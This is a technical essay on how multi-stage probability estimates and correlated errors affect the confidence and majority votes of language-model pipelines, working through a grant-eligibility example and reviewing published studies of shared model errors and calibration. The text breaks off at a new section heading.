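Neglected alternatives probably cause less of the error in a typical case than dependence does. Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage that the sixth, a convention fight, never took place. Yet removing the sixth stage raises Silver's figure only from 1.6% to 3.1%, whereas the dependence in the invented model raises it to 11%. Many lists of stages are also written so that the conclusion more or less implies the premises, which leaves little probability for other routes. However, Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam question whether losing any one stage would really have ended Trump's campaign, and if several stages were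 optional, the alternatives would matter more.

### Is it a fallacy at all?

Yudkowsky calls this way of reasoning "a doomed methodology" and concludes that nobody should use it. He criticized, among other examples, the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics works, meaning that future doctors could revive a person frozen after death. Kaufman (2016) responds in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* by testing his own model against each part of the criticism.

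He says his probabilities were conditional. For example, he estimated the chance of his cryonics organisation going out of business only for futures in which society had not collapsed. He also tried to imagine the later stages, and gave a low probability to simulation being too expensive because computers will probably be cheap if technology gets far enough to simulate a person. He knew of no serious alternative to simulation, since he put physical revival below 0.1%. He denies being a motivated sceptic who keeps adding stages, because he wanted cryonics to work and chose the probability at which he would sign up before he built the model. He does concede that updating on imagined successes is hard, and that this is a reason to take such predictions less seriously.

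Kaufman also objects that two examples are too few to show that the method usually fails. He thinks it works well for conversion funnels, where a business estimates what share of people will complete a series of steps from the rate at each step. He cites no figures, but there is good reason to expect funnels to work. A business can count how many of the people who reached a step went on to the next, so the rates are already conditional, and nobody lowers a counted 98% to 80% out of modesty. Silver had no such counts. A pipeline is like the funnel if its developer has checked all the subanswers on the same files, and closer to Silver's case if it relies on a model's guesses about each premise.

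A commenter on *Generalization and the Multiple Stage Fallacy* jokes about the "multiple stage fallacy fallacy", the belief that the chain rule is false. The rule is true, but the commenter says people misapply it when they treat optional stages as required or fail to imagine what they would have learned by the time they reach a later one. This seems right, and it narrows Yudkowsky's conclusion considerably. A low product is not evidence of a mistake until someone finds the stage that is wrong. Experiments are needed to determine whether splitting an estimate helps on average.

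### Long lists of alternatives

The same reluctance to use extreme numbers makes estimates too high when the list contains routes to an outcome instead of hurdles. Suppose twenty mutually exclusive routes each have a true probability of 1%, for a total of 20%. Someone who finds 1% too dismissive and gives each route 3% gets 60%. If the routes can occur together, adding their probabilities also counts the overlap more than once. People seldom write such sums down. More often they say that something could happen in many ways, and the listener overestimates the total probability.

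The psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed an account of why this persuades people in 1994. In their *support theory*, people judge descriptions of events, not the events themselves. Each description has a degree of support, which is how strong the evidence for it seems, and the judged probability of A as against B is:

support for A / (support for A + support for B)

People usually give a general description less support than they give its parts in total once the parts are spelled out, or *unpacked*. Suppose an officer gives a support of 3 to "ineligible for some reason" and 7 to "eligible", which makes ineligibility 30% likely. If a colleague then lists the five ways to be ineligible and each gets a support of 1, the estimated probability of ineligibility rises to 5/12, or 42%, though nobody has learned anything about the applicant.

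Each stage in a list is a possible point of failure, so unpacking an outcome into stages can lower the estimated chance that all of them succeed, as easily as unpacking alternatives raises their estimated total. Kaufman admits that his first cryonics model had this problem, with so many "other" categories that the chance of failing for other reasons came to 75%. He revised the model, but Yudkowsky still regarded the new version as an unpacking trick.

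### Checks to run on a list of stages

Most of these checks need only a second set of estimates.

- Estimate the stages in a different order. If the product changes, at least one conditional probability is wrong.
- For the last two stages, write down what an observer would have learned from seeing all the earlier ones succeed, and then estimate them again. Silver's 25% against the market's 75% is the kind of gap to look for.
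- Merge stages and repeat the estimate. Carlsmith, in the discussion of his *Draft report*, mentions an appendix that restates his argument with fewer premises. He also warns that leaving a claim whole can hide how many things it requires, so a changed answer doesn't show which version is right.
- Apply the same stages to the rivals. Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam note that each of the 17 original Republican candidates faced similar hurdles. At 1.6% each, their chances add up to 27%, although one of them was almost certain to win.
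- Turn the question round, as Carlsmith's appendix also does. In *Eli's review of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, the forecaster Eli Lifland worries that listing the steps to catastrophe, when one could list the steps to lasting safety, biases readers towards low estimates of the risk. The choice can decide the answer: an engineer who won't go above 99% for a dam surviving any one year gives it only a 37% chance of lasting a century.
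- Ask of each stage whether the conclusion could still be true if it failed. If so, estimate the second term of the formula, even roughly.
- Decide beforehand what figure would change the decision, as Kaufman did, so that there is less temptation to keep adding stages until the product is low enough.

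## What correlated errors do to a conjunction and to a vote

In the invented model of Trump's campaign, each stage he passed made the next pass more likely, so the product rule gave too low a probability. Subanswers can also depend on one another when they share a source of error, such as a badly scanned report. If each subanswer's accuracy stays the same, errors with a shared cause raise the chance that all the subanswers are right. They also make voting less useful, because several calls then give the wrong answer at once.

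### Two premises

Count a right subanswer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If the subanswer is right with probability p, this score averages p, and its standard deviation (a measure of how much it varies) is √(p(1 − p)). The product of two such scores is 1 only when both subanswers are right, so the average of that product is the joint probability. The *covariance* is the joint probability minus p₁p₂, the figure from the product rule. Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the *correlation*, ρ, which always lies between −1 and 1. Rearranging gives the formula that Lin and colleagues use for two steps of an agent's run:

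P(both right) = p₁p₂ + ρ × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

The charity and income subanswers were each right in 90 of the 100 applications that staff checked, and both were right in 86. Their covariance is 0.86 − 0.81 = 0.05, and each has a standard deviation of 0.3, so their correlation is 0.05/0.09, or 0.56. The probability that both are right would be 81% with no correlation and 90% with a correlation of 1, because the two would then always be wrong together. Negative correlation could lower it only to 80%, which would happen if the two were never wrong on the same application, a correlation of −0.11.

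Independent errors would have spoiled 19 applications on average, but these 20 errors overlapped so much that they spoiled only 14.

### Ten premises and one bad document

Suppose ten calls read the same document, each to check a different premise. One document in ten is bad. Each subanswer is right 99% of the time if the document is good and 50% of the time if it is bad. Given the document's quality, the errors are independent.

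The accuracy of each subanswer is 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.99 = 94.1%. The chance that all ten are right is 0.1 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.9 × 0.99¹⁰ = 81.4%, whereas the product rule gives 0.941¹⁰ = 54.4%.

| Premises | All right, with a shared document | Product rule |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| 5 | 85.9% | 73.8% |
| 10 | 81.4% | 54.4% |
| 20 | 73.6% | 29.6% |

About 85% of the errors fall on the bad documents, where another error rarely matters because the verdict is already wrong. The correlation between any two subanswers is 0.39, lower than for the charity and income calls, but the product rule's estimate for ten premises is still 27 points too low.

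The direction of the effect doesn't depend on these numbers. If a document gives every subanswer an accuracy of a, all n are right with probability aⁿ. The average of aⁿ over all documents is never lower than the nth power of the average accuracy. The same holds when subanswers differ in difficulty, as long as a document that makes one more reliable never makes another less reliable.

### The same errors in a vote

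Now suppose three calls all use the document to check the same premise, and the pipeline takes the majority answer. A single call is wrong 5.9% of the time. If the errors were independent, the majority would be wrong only 1.0% of the time. With the shared document, the majority is almost never wrong when the document is good but is wrong half the time when it is bad, so the overall error rate is 5.0%.

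Voting has removed only the occasional errors on good documents. Five independent calls would reduce the error rate to 0.2%, but five calls that share the document reduce it only to 5.0%, and 51 would give the same rate. Voting with a large panel can even increase the error rate. If calls were right only 40% of the time on a bad document, a single call would err 6.9% of the time, but the majority of a very large panel would err almost 10% of the time because it would be wrong on nearly every bad document.

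*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) presents a voting design whose basic analysis assumes that calls with different random seeds make independent errors. (The seed determines the chance choices a model makes while writing.) Different seeds can make the calls independent given the document, as the example already assumes, but every call still reads the same bad document. The design also assumes that calls seldom agree on a wrong answer. With m possible answers, it puts the chance that all the erring calls agree at no more than 1/(m − 1). For a yes-or-no question, m is 2, so this limit is 1, which gives no protection.

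Suppose three calls are each wrong on six of 100 applications. In a conjunction, where each call checks a different premise, one error is enough to make the verdict on an application wrong, while in a majority vote, where all three check the same premise, it takes two.

| Where the 18 errors fall | All three right | Majority wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 18 applications with one error each | 82 | 0 |
| Independently (average) | 83.1 | 1.0 |
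| 3 applications with three errors, 9 with one | 88 | 3 |
| 9 applications with two errors each | 91 | 9 |
| 6 applications with three errors each | 94 | 6 |

The conjunction is most accurate when the errors coincide completely. When they come in pairs, the vote is at its least accurate and produces nine wrong majorities, compared with six errors from a single call.

### Calibrated steps, miscalibrated product

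Lin and colleagues prove (Proposition 1) that the confidence in every step of a run can be calibrated while the product of those confidences is too high or too low. Their proof is the coin example from the discussion of calibration. The two confidences of 50% multiply to 25%, which is too low if both steps need heads (a correlation of 1) and too high if the first needs heads and the second needs tails (a correlation of −1).

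The ten-premise example shows the same problem with less extreme numbers. A model that assigns 94.1% confidence to every subanswer, regardless of document quality, is calibrated at each step, but its product is 54%. A model that can detect bad documents assigns 50% to subanswers based on them and 99% to the rest. It is also calibrated at each step, and its products are correct, at 0.1% for bad documents and 90% for good ones. Multiplying works for this model because its confidence depends on document quality, which is what the errors have in common.

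Lin and colleagues point out that their proof depends on how one defines a successful step. They count a step as successful if it achieves its own aim, but one could instead require that the whole run can still succeed afterwards. In the case where the first step needs the coin to land heads and the second needs tails, heads makes the second step fail and tails makes the first fail. Under the alternative definition the first step never succeeds, so a stated confidence of 50% is no longer calibrated.

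They conclude that this definition removes the problem, but that nobody can observe during a run whether it can still succeed. Estimating that is the original task. The definition also seems to remove only half of the problem. If both steps succeed on heads, each still succeeds half of the time under the new definition, so the product is still 25% when the true probability is 50%. A run that has lost its chance of success never regains it, so under this definition success at a late step implies success at every earlier one. The product can therefore be too low but never too high.

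The local definition is the natural one for the grant pipeline, because staff can look up whether an applicant is a charity without knowing the other four subanswers.

### How each step depends on all the earlier ones

Proposition 2 expresses the joint probability minus the product of the marginals as a sum, with one term for each subanswer after the first. Each term contains the difference q − p, where q is the probability that the subanswer is right given that all the earlier ones are, and p is its marginal probability. This difference is multiplied by the probability that all the earlier subanswers are right and by the marginals of all the later ones.

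For the 100 applications that staff checked, the calculation looks like this:

| Subanswer | p | q | q − p, in points | Contribution to the gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 90% | 95.6% | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| Region | 96% | 97.7% | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| Project length | 97% | 98.8% | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Other grants | 95% | 96.4% | 1.4 | 1.2 |

The contributions add up to 8.3 points, which is the gap between the true 80% and the product rule's 71.7%. More than half of that gap comes from the link between charity and income. The gap can't exceed the sum of the q − p column, which is about 10 points.

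Each difference depends on a correlation between the subanswer and a single fact, namely whether all the earlier subanswers were right. If R is the probability that they were, then:

q − p = correlation × √(p(1 − p)) × √((1 − R)/R)

The last factor grows as R falls, from 1/3 when R is 90% to 3 when R is 10%, so late in a long chain the same correlation produces a gap between q and p that is nine times as wide. The limit is therefore less useful for long chains. In a 20-step case that Lin and colleagues call representative, the limit passes 100 points, and so rules nothing out, once the correlations reach about 0.13.

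Measuring only the correlation between each pair of subanswers would be easier, but it is enough only for two premises, not for three. The 18 errors above could fall in nine applications, with two errors in each, spread evenly over the three pairs of calls. All three calls would then be right in 91 applications, and the majority would be wrong in nine. The same number of errors could instead fall in twelve applications, with three errors in each of three applications and one in each of the other nine. All three calls would then be right in 88 applications, and the majority would be wrong in three. Any two calls share three errors in both cases, so the pairwise correlations are identical (0.47).

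Positive pairwise correlations don't guarantee that the product rule is too low. Suppose each of three subanswers is wrong in 100 of 1,000 applications. All three are wrong together in 12 applications, and every other error occurs alone. Any two subanswers are then wrong together 12 times, more than the 10 times expected from independent errors. All three are right in 724 applications, but the product rule gives 729. This can't happen when the errors come from a shared cause like the bad document.

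### Claims that correlation lowers joint success

Some recent papers get the direction of the effect wrong. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, ran ten open-weight models on 396 tasks of different lengths. They argue that positively correlated errors make long tasks fail more often than independent errors would. For T steps with an error rate of ε, they set the covariance between any two failures to ρε² and derive a ceiling on the probability that every step succeeds:

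exp(−εT − ρε²T(T − 1)/2)

This ceiling falls as ρ rises, and two steps are enough to test it. Let ε be 0.1 and ρ be 5, which means a covariance of 0.05 and an ordinary correlation of 0.56. (This ρ can exceed 1 because it isn't an ordinary correlation.) The joint probability is 0.81 + 0.05 = 0.86, which is above the ceiling of exp(−0.25) = 0.78. The charity and income subanswers have these same figures.

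The last step of the derivation is wrong. Khanal and colleagues correctly show that correlation increases the variance of the number of failed steps, but they then infer that fewer runs have no failures. The average number of failures stays at εT, so if some runs have many more failures than average, others must have fewer. In the ten-premise example, the average is 0.59 errors with or without correlation. Correlation raises the variance from 0.56 to 2.5 and the share of cases without any error from 54% to 81%, even though the claimed ceiling is 21%.

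In tests by Khanal and colleagues, the model Qwen3 30B completed 75.8% of the short tasks but only 22.2% of the long ones. If a long task were equivalent to four short ones, the model should have completed 0.758⁴, or 33%, of the long tasks. They attribute the shortfall to positive correlation, but at a fixed step accuracy, positive correlation would have raised the result above 33%. More likely, the long tasks had harder steps, or more than four times as many steps as the short tasks. Khanal and colleagues also report that GLM-4.5 Air ended 1% of its short runs, but 25% of its very long ones, before finishing the first subtask. Tasks that are harder from the start would explain that at least as well as errors that build up.

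The mistake also affects their advice to prioritize reducing the correlation between errors over reducing the error rate alone. A developer who lowered the correlation and left the error rate unchanged would usually get fewer error-free runs.

Mannem, Mahjabin and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models*, make a similar claim about small models they trained on puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. They calculate the probability of solving a puzzle in L moves as (1 − ε)^L. They call this an upper bound because an error can make the next move harder, which they say can only reduce success. But success in this calculation requires every move to be correct, so a run fails at its first wrong move, and the difficulty of later moves doesn't affect the result. If ε is the error rate when all earlier moves were correct, the formula is exact. If ε is an average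 that includes the higher error rate after a mistake, the formula underestimates the probability of success.

According to a more cautious version of the claim in *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), if n elements are each right with probability p, the chance of a fully correct output can fall below pⁿ when one wrong assumption makes many later elements fail together. But with p fixed, failing together raises that chance. It falls below pⁿ only if errors are spread over more outputs than independent errors would be. That could happen if a model had a limited budget for each application, so that careful work on one premise left less for the next.

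### When one error leads to more

A model that has made one mistake may be more likely to make another. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment in which a model's accuracy fell after researchers inserted wrong outputs into its history. They also cite a coding agent whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time after a failed edit. Harder tasks may account for some of that difference.

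The effect of correlated errors on a confidence figure depends on how the developer measured accuracy. Suppose each step of a ten-step pipeline is right 98% of the time if every earlier step was right, and 60% of the time after any error. The probability that all ten steps are right is 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, regardless of the accuracy after an error. A developer who measures accuracy in live runs will see it fall from 98% at the first step to 92% at the tenth, and multiplying the ten figures gives 58%, which is far too low. A developer who supplies correct earlier results in each test will measure 98% at every step, and multiplying those figures gives the correct 82%. However, that developer will overestimate how often the tenth step is right in live runs, and will expect 0.2 errors per run when the average is 0.52.

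Testing only on good documents is a more serious mistake. In the ten-premise example, each subanswer would then appear to be 99% accurate, and the product would be 90% when the true figure is 81%. The nine-point gap exists because the bad documents lower the accuracy of each subanswer from 99% to 94.1%, not because the errors are correlated. If the same number of errors had occurred independently, the joint probability would have been only 54%.

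Correlation can also do harm when a run can recover from an error. The puzzle tests by Mannem and colleagues allow recovery, because a model can use up to twice the minimum number of moves and so make up for a wasted one. The table below gives the success rate of a ten-step run by the number of errors it can recover from, using the error rates from the document example.

| Errors the run can survive | Errors share a document | Independent errors |
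|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81% | 54% |
| 1 | 90% | 89% |
| 2 | 91% | 98% |

If a single error makes the run fail, the run is a conjunction, and the shared cause raises its chance of success. If the run can tolerate two errors, it behaves more like a vote. The shared cause then lowers its chance of success, because three or more independent errors are rare, while a bad document causes five on average.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the value of recovery with a simple model. At each step, a clean run has a 3% chance of picking up an error, and a run with an error has a 5% chance of failing permanently. After 100 steps, about 10% of runs are still going if recovery is impossible, compared with about 60% if a run with an error has a 25% chance of recovering at each step. An error that makes the model worse at noticing its own mistakes would lower the chance of recovery, and more runs would fail. The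 grant pipeline runs each question once and repairs nothing, so this effect can't change its "eligible" verdicts.

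## How often language models make the same mistakes

The error of the product rule and the benefit of a vote both depend on how strongly the subanswers' errors correlate. Researchers usually measure this correlation by giving several models the same questions, so their figures apply directly to votes and checks, where several calls deal with one premise. The grant verdict depends instead on how errors correlate across different premises of the same application, which developers have to measure on their own files.

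### Choosing the same wrong answer

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models on three datasets. Two are sets of multiple-choice results from public leaderboards. The one from Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, covers 349 models on 12,032 questions, and the one from HELM, a Stanford benchmark, covers 71 models on 14,042. For the third, 20 models rated how well 60 CVs fitted 30 job descriptions, and the researchers rated 450 of the 1,800 pairs by hand for comparison.

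Two accurate models often agree because both are right, so Kim and colleagues looked only at questions that both models got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. HELM questions have three wrong options, so random choice would give 33% agreement, but the average pair agreed 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have nine wrong options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. For the CVs, they measured how far each model's ratings were from the human ratings. These differences had a correlation of about 0.65 between models from different companies.

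Kim and colleagues then ran a regression to see which pairs agree most. On the Hugging Face data, two models from the same company agreed 6.6 points more often than other pairs, and two with the same base architecture agreed 7.6 points more often. On HELM, a shared company added only 2.2 points, while two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 14 points more often than two average ones. The regression explains 34% of the variation between pairs on Hugging Face and 61% on HELM. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the HELM questions that both missed, though the researchers know of no public link between the two models.

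The measure has an acknowledged weakness. Some wrong options are closer to the truth than others, so two good models that have each ruled out the absurd ones will often choose the same wrong answer from those left, even if they share no particular flaw. The measure is also useless for yes-or-no questions like those in the grant pipeline, where two wrong answers always agree.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, use a measure that works for both kinds of question:

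similarity = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 90 of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. By chance they would agree on 82, with both right on 81 and both wrong on one. If they agree on 92, that is 10 more than chance out of a possible 18, so their similarity is 10/18, or 0.56. For multiple-choice questions, the measure also uses the probability each model gives to each option. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its band. Similarity rose with accuracy. It was only slightly higher on harder questions, so Goel and colleagues doubt that difficulty explains the trend.

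Shared mistakes distort the results when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the answer key for the rest. This judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from its own company, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had made the same mistake. It underrated more accurate models because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong. Goel and colleagues had nine judges grade 39 models without an answer key, and each judge gave higher marks to models similar to itself, even after allowing for accuracy. They also found that a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels improved more when the two were less alike.

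### What three correlated forecasters are worth

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 yes-or-no questions with known outcomes from the forecasting site Metaculus. A forecast's error is the stated probability minus the outcome, which is 1 for yes and 0 for no. The errors of GPT-4o and Claude had a correlation of 0.82, and the other two pairs had correlations of 0.75 and 0.74, for an average of 0.77. Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters.

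A standard formula converts such a correlation into an *effective number* of independent forecasters. If n forecasters have errors of equal variance and an average correlation of ρ, then averaging their forecasts reduces the variance of the error as much as averaging this many independent ones:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Three forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.77 are worth 3/2.54, or about 1.2, independent forecasters. Spiro gives 1.3, which is the limit for an unlimited number of such forecasters (1/0.77). Three people would be worth 1.9 at a correlation of 0.3 and 2.5 at 0.1.

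The contrast with people is less certain than it looks, because a surprising outcome pushes all forecasters' errors in the same direction. Suppose each event in a set has a 20% chance of happening, and each forecaster independently says either 5% or 35% at random. Their errors still have a correlation of 0.88, because every forecast is far too low whenever one of the events happens.

Unforeseeable outcomes can't explain all of the error the models share, since the Metaculus crowd had a Brier score of 0.084 on the same questions and the best model had 0.161. The models' errors have an average variance of about 0.163, of which about 0.125 is common to any two models. If 0.084 of that was unforeseeable, subtracting it from both figures leaves 0.041 shared out of 0.079, a correlation of about 0.5. This estimate is rough, and some of the remaining error may come from recent news that the crowd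 could follow and the models could not.

Spiro's range for people comes from a paper published in 2014, a year before Metaculus opened, so it can't have been measured on these questions. The models are also old, with GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro dating from 2024. Leaked answers are a smaller worry, because the average correlation was 0.78 after Spiro removed 154 questions whose outcomes the models had probably seen in training.

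*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) offers a better comparison with people. Nine models from seven families judged whether the second sentence in each of 1,000 pairs followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. On this and two similar datasets, Kohli estimates that ten people are equivalent to between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, which implies correlations of only 0.08 to 0.16. But Kohli takes the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, so a mistake that most people make never counts as an error. The true gap between models and people is therefore probably smaller than these figures suggest.

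### Newer models, repeated samples and mixed providers

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested more recent models on choosing the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were right 91% to 93% of the time on 400 pairs, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (Fortuna and Bertalanič, 2026) studied 15 smaller open models on 529 questions that call for a rough numerical estimate. Two answers from the same model had an error correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for answers from different models.

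| Source | Answers combined | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spiro | 3 models from different companies | 0.77 | 1.2 |
| Kohli | 9 models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 3 Gemini models | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues | 6 frontier and 5 small open models | 0.19 | 3.8 |
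| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 30 answers from one model | 0.91 | 1.1 |
| Fortuna and Bertalanič | 1 answer from each of 15 models | 0.59 | 1.6 |

The tasks differ too much to compare results between studies, but comparisons within a study are informative. Asking a different model gives more new information than asking the same one again. Whether that model comes from another company seems to matter much less. Across the six leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, pairs from different companies had an average correlation of 0.42, and pairs of Gemini models averaged 0.40. In Kohli's study, the three most correlated pairs were all from different companies, and Claude and Gemini had the highest correlation (0.60).

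The correlation between the errors of a leading model and those of a small open one was only 0.07. But the small models were right just 66% of the time, and most of their errors were on items that the leading models usually got right. With error rates so far apart, the correlation couldn't have exceeded about 0.5 even if the small models had missed everything the leading ones missed. Adding five small models to the six leading ones doubled the effective number but raised the accuracy of the majority only from 90.0% to 91.5%. The effective number measures redundancy, which can fall when the added models make many mistakes that the others don't.

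Step-by-step reasoning may make shared errors more common. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested the same models with reasoning on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to a question matched more often with reasoning on. When Kohli's nine models reasoned before answering, the correlation between their errors rose from 0.39 to 0.46.

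Mixing models can still help if the developer chooses them by how they behave. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026), the best way to use five forecasts per question was to spread them over four models, including Grok 4 and a specially trained open model, whose forecasts differed most from the others. *Diverse by Reasoning* (2026) reports that three models picked for differences in how they reasoned on earlier tasks beat a vote of 25. In *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), Peng, Luo and colleagues found a pair of weaker forecasters that matched or beat the strongest single model in 11 of 16 groups. Each group had about 70 pairs of weaker forecasters on average, so the result shows that good pairs exist but doesn't show that a randomly chosen pair will help.

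### How failures come to be shared inside a pipeline

The simplest cause of repeated mistakes is using one model for every step. If the same model splits the question, answers the parts and reviews the result, a gap in its knowledge affects all three steps. The logs then list one model name for every call, and the wrong answers tend to be of one kind, such as those where the model never recognises Scottish charity numbers. A developer can rerun a sample with another model and check whether the errors occur in different files.

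Several model calls may also depend on one source, in which case the errors cluster by document. When a file has two or more wrong subanswers, they cite the same page, and a clean copy of that page corrects several answers at once. Using different models doesn't remove this problem if they all read the same bad scan.

If a call's prompt includes an earlier call's answer, the call can repeat a wrong figure from that answer. The developer can test for this by rerunning the later call without the earlier answers. When calls agree after their prompts included each other's answers, the agreement is weak evidence that the answers are correct. When Fortuna and Bertalanič let models debate, the spread of answers within a team fell by 93%, while the team's shared error hardly changed.

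A misreading of the task can do similar damage. Suppose a local branch of a national charity applies, and the instructions lead every call to treat the national body as "the applicant". The answers on income, region and existing grants may then all be wrong, although each call read its document correctly. The models' explanations will repeat the same mistaken phrase, and the errors may start on the day someone edited the instructions. In the data from Fortuna and Bertalanič, some runs used different versions of the prompt. For one model, this alone gave answers from the same run a correlation of up to 0.65, after they had removed the model's average error on each question. Repeating the call doesn't correct a misreading. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), a Gemini model kept making the same mistakes, such as counting one person twice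 across two shots, so a majority of three runs scored below a single run.

The last cause is a checker trained on similar data, which is harder to spot because the logs show two different model names. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), a Gemma model and a large Qwen model, from different developers, made more similar errors than two Qwen models of different sizes. The developer can measure how often the checker approves subanswers that staff know to be wrong. A high rate could mean that the checker misses errors in general or that it makes the same errors as the first model. To tell these apart, the developer can ask the checker the original question without showing it the first answer, and see whether it makes the same mistake.

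### Estimating the correlation from a labelled sample

1. Draw a random sample of past applications of the kind the confidence figure will cover, and have staff establish the right answers without seeing the model's.
2. Mark each subanswer 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right, with one row per application and one column per call.
3. Calculate the correlation between each pair of columns (the covariance divided by both standard deviations).
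4. For several calls on one premise, average the correlations and compute the effective number. For a conjunction, also count the rows with no errors, because pairwise correlations don't determine that figure.
5. Estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole applications, since the answers within one application aren't independent evidence.

Suppose two calls are each wrong on 20 of 400 applications, and both are wrong on 8. If their errors were independent, we would expect both to be wrong on only one. The correlation between their errors is (0.02 − 0.0025)/0.0475, or 0.37. It would be 0.21 with 5 shared errors and 0.53 with 11, so even 400 applications give only a rough estimate when the calls are accurate. Kohli's estimates stabilized after about 200 items, but those models were wrong on roughly a third of the items.

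The main pitfall is that questions vary in difficulty. Suppose half of the questions are easy, with an error rate of 2% for each of two models, and half are hard, with an error rate of 38% for each. Even if the models' errors are independent within each half, their errors have a correlation of 0.20 overall, because both models do worse on the hard half.

Whether to correct the correlation between errors for difficulty depends on how it will be used. An officer who receives easy and hard applications unsorted needs the uncorrected correlation, because hard cases produce errors that coincide. Fortuna and Bertalanič found that repeated answers from one model were independent once the question was fixed, yet 30 of them gave only as much information as 1.1 fully independent answers, because they all shared the model's average error on that question. A developer who wants to know whether two models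 share a flaw should instead compare them within groups of questions of similar difficulty.

That requires a measure of difficulty, and each available measure has gaps. Kohli grouped items by how much people disagreed about them and found that this explained little of the correlation, but the items people disagree about may not be the ones that confuse models. Hossain and colleagues used the error rates of small open models, and the correlation between leading models barely changed. But the small models' errors were so weakly related to the leading models' errors that this correction could hardly have had much effect. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) estimates how often all the other models' wrong answers coincide on each question, and uses this as the baseline for the pair being tested. If all the models share a blind spot,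 though, the baseline will count it as difficulty.

Wrong labels cause a similar problem, which is worst for accurate models. If 4% of the labels on yes-or-no questions are wrong, and two models each make independent errors on 4% of questions, both appear to be about 92% accurate, with an error correlation of 0.46. This is uncomfortably close to what Hossain and colleagues report for leading models. They found that random label errors had little effect, but they tested this only on the open models, whose real errors outnumber those created by wrong labels. A second person should recheck every item that several models got "wrong", along with a random sample of the rest, because staff and models can make the same mistake, and the answer is then marked correct.

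## What tests show about the confidence of multi-step answers

In tests, pipelines have mostly overstated their chance of being right. Multiplying calibrated confidences would usually understate it, because errors with a shared cause make the product too low. The most detailed evidence comes from Lin and colleagues, who ran three experiments in which a model stated its confidence at every step. In all three, the overall confidence was far above the true success rate, though not always for the same reason.

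### Four unrelated questions in a row

The simplest experiment resembles the grant pipeline. Lin and colleagues put questions into chains of four and counted a chain as right only if all four answers were right. The questions were school maths problems from the GSM8K collection or trivia questions from TriviaQA. Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024, stated a confidence in each answer, and the product of the four served as the confidence in the chain. The model answered the four questions either in one conversation or in four separate ones. Each condition had 150 chains.

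| Condition | Single answers right | ECE of single answers | Accuracy to the fourth power | Chains right | ECE of chains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, one conversation | 78% | 0.18 | 37% | 42% | 0.42 |
| Maths, separate | 79% | 0.18 | 39% | 38% | 0.53 |
| Trivia, one conversation | 74% | 0.16 | 30% | 29% | 0.36 |
| Trivia, separate | 73% | 0.20 | 28% | 29% | 0.47 |

The model stated 90% to 98% confidence in single answers, but only 73% to 79% of them were right. The product of the confidences in a chain averaged 65% to 91%, but only 29% to 42% of chains were right. The expected calibration error (ECE) of the chains was 2.3 to 2.9 times that of the single answers.

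The product rule did not cause the error. Multiplying the subanswers' measured accuracies instead of their stated confidences gives a figure within about one percentage point of the true success rate in three conditions and 5 points too low in the fourth.

Errors clearly tended to occur together only in that other condition, maths in one conversation. There the stated confidences multiplied to 84% on average, twice the true success rate of 42%. The measured accuracies multiply to 37%, so the model's overconfidence in single answers added 47 points to the overestimate. The correlation between errors raised the true success rate from 37% to 42%, which reduced the overestimate by 5 points. Lin and colleagues' formula subtracts those 5 points, although they print both amounts with a plus sign, as if both added to the overestimate.

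They also fitted a formula that predicts a chain's success from the stated confidences alone, without information about how errors correlate. It reduced the chains' ECE to between 0.04 and 0.18, which again suggests that the stated confidences were the main problem.

The experiment tells us little about how strongly errors correlate in a real pipeline, because the questions were unrelated and only the shared conversation could link the errors. The one clear correlation was weak (0.09, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.02 to 0.16), and Lin and colleagues didn't correct for having tested four conditions. The 5-point figure is therefore uncertain, but the 47-point figure doesn't depend on that correlation.

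### Forecasts made during a search

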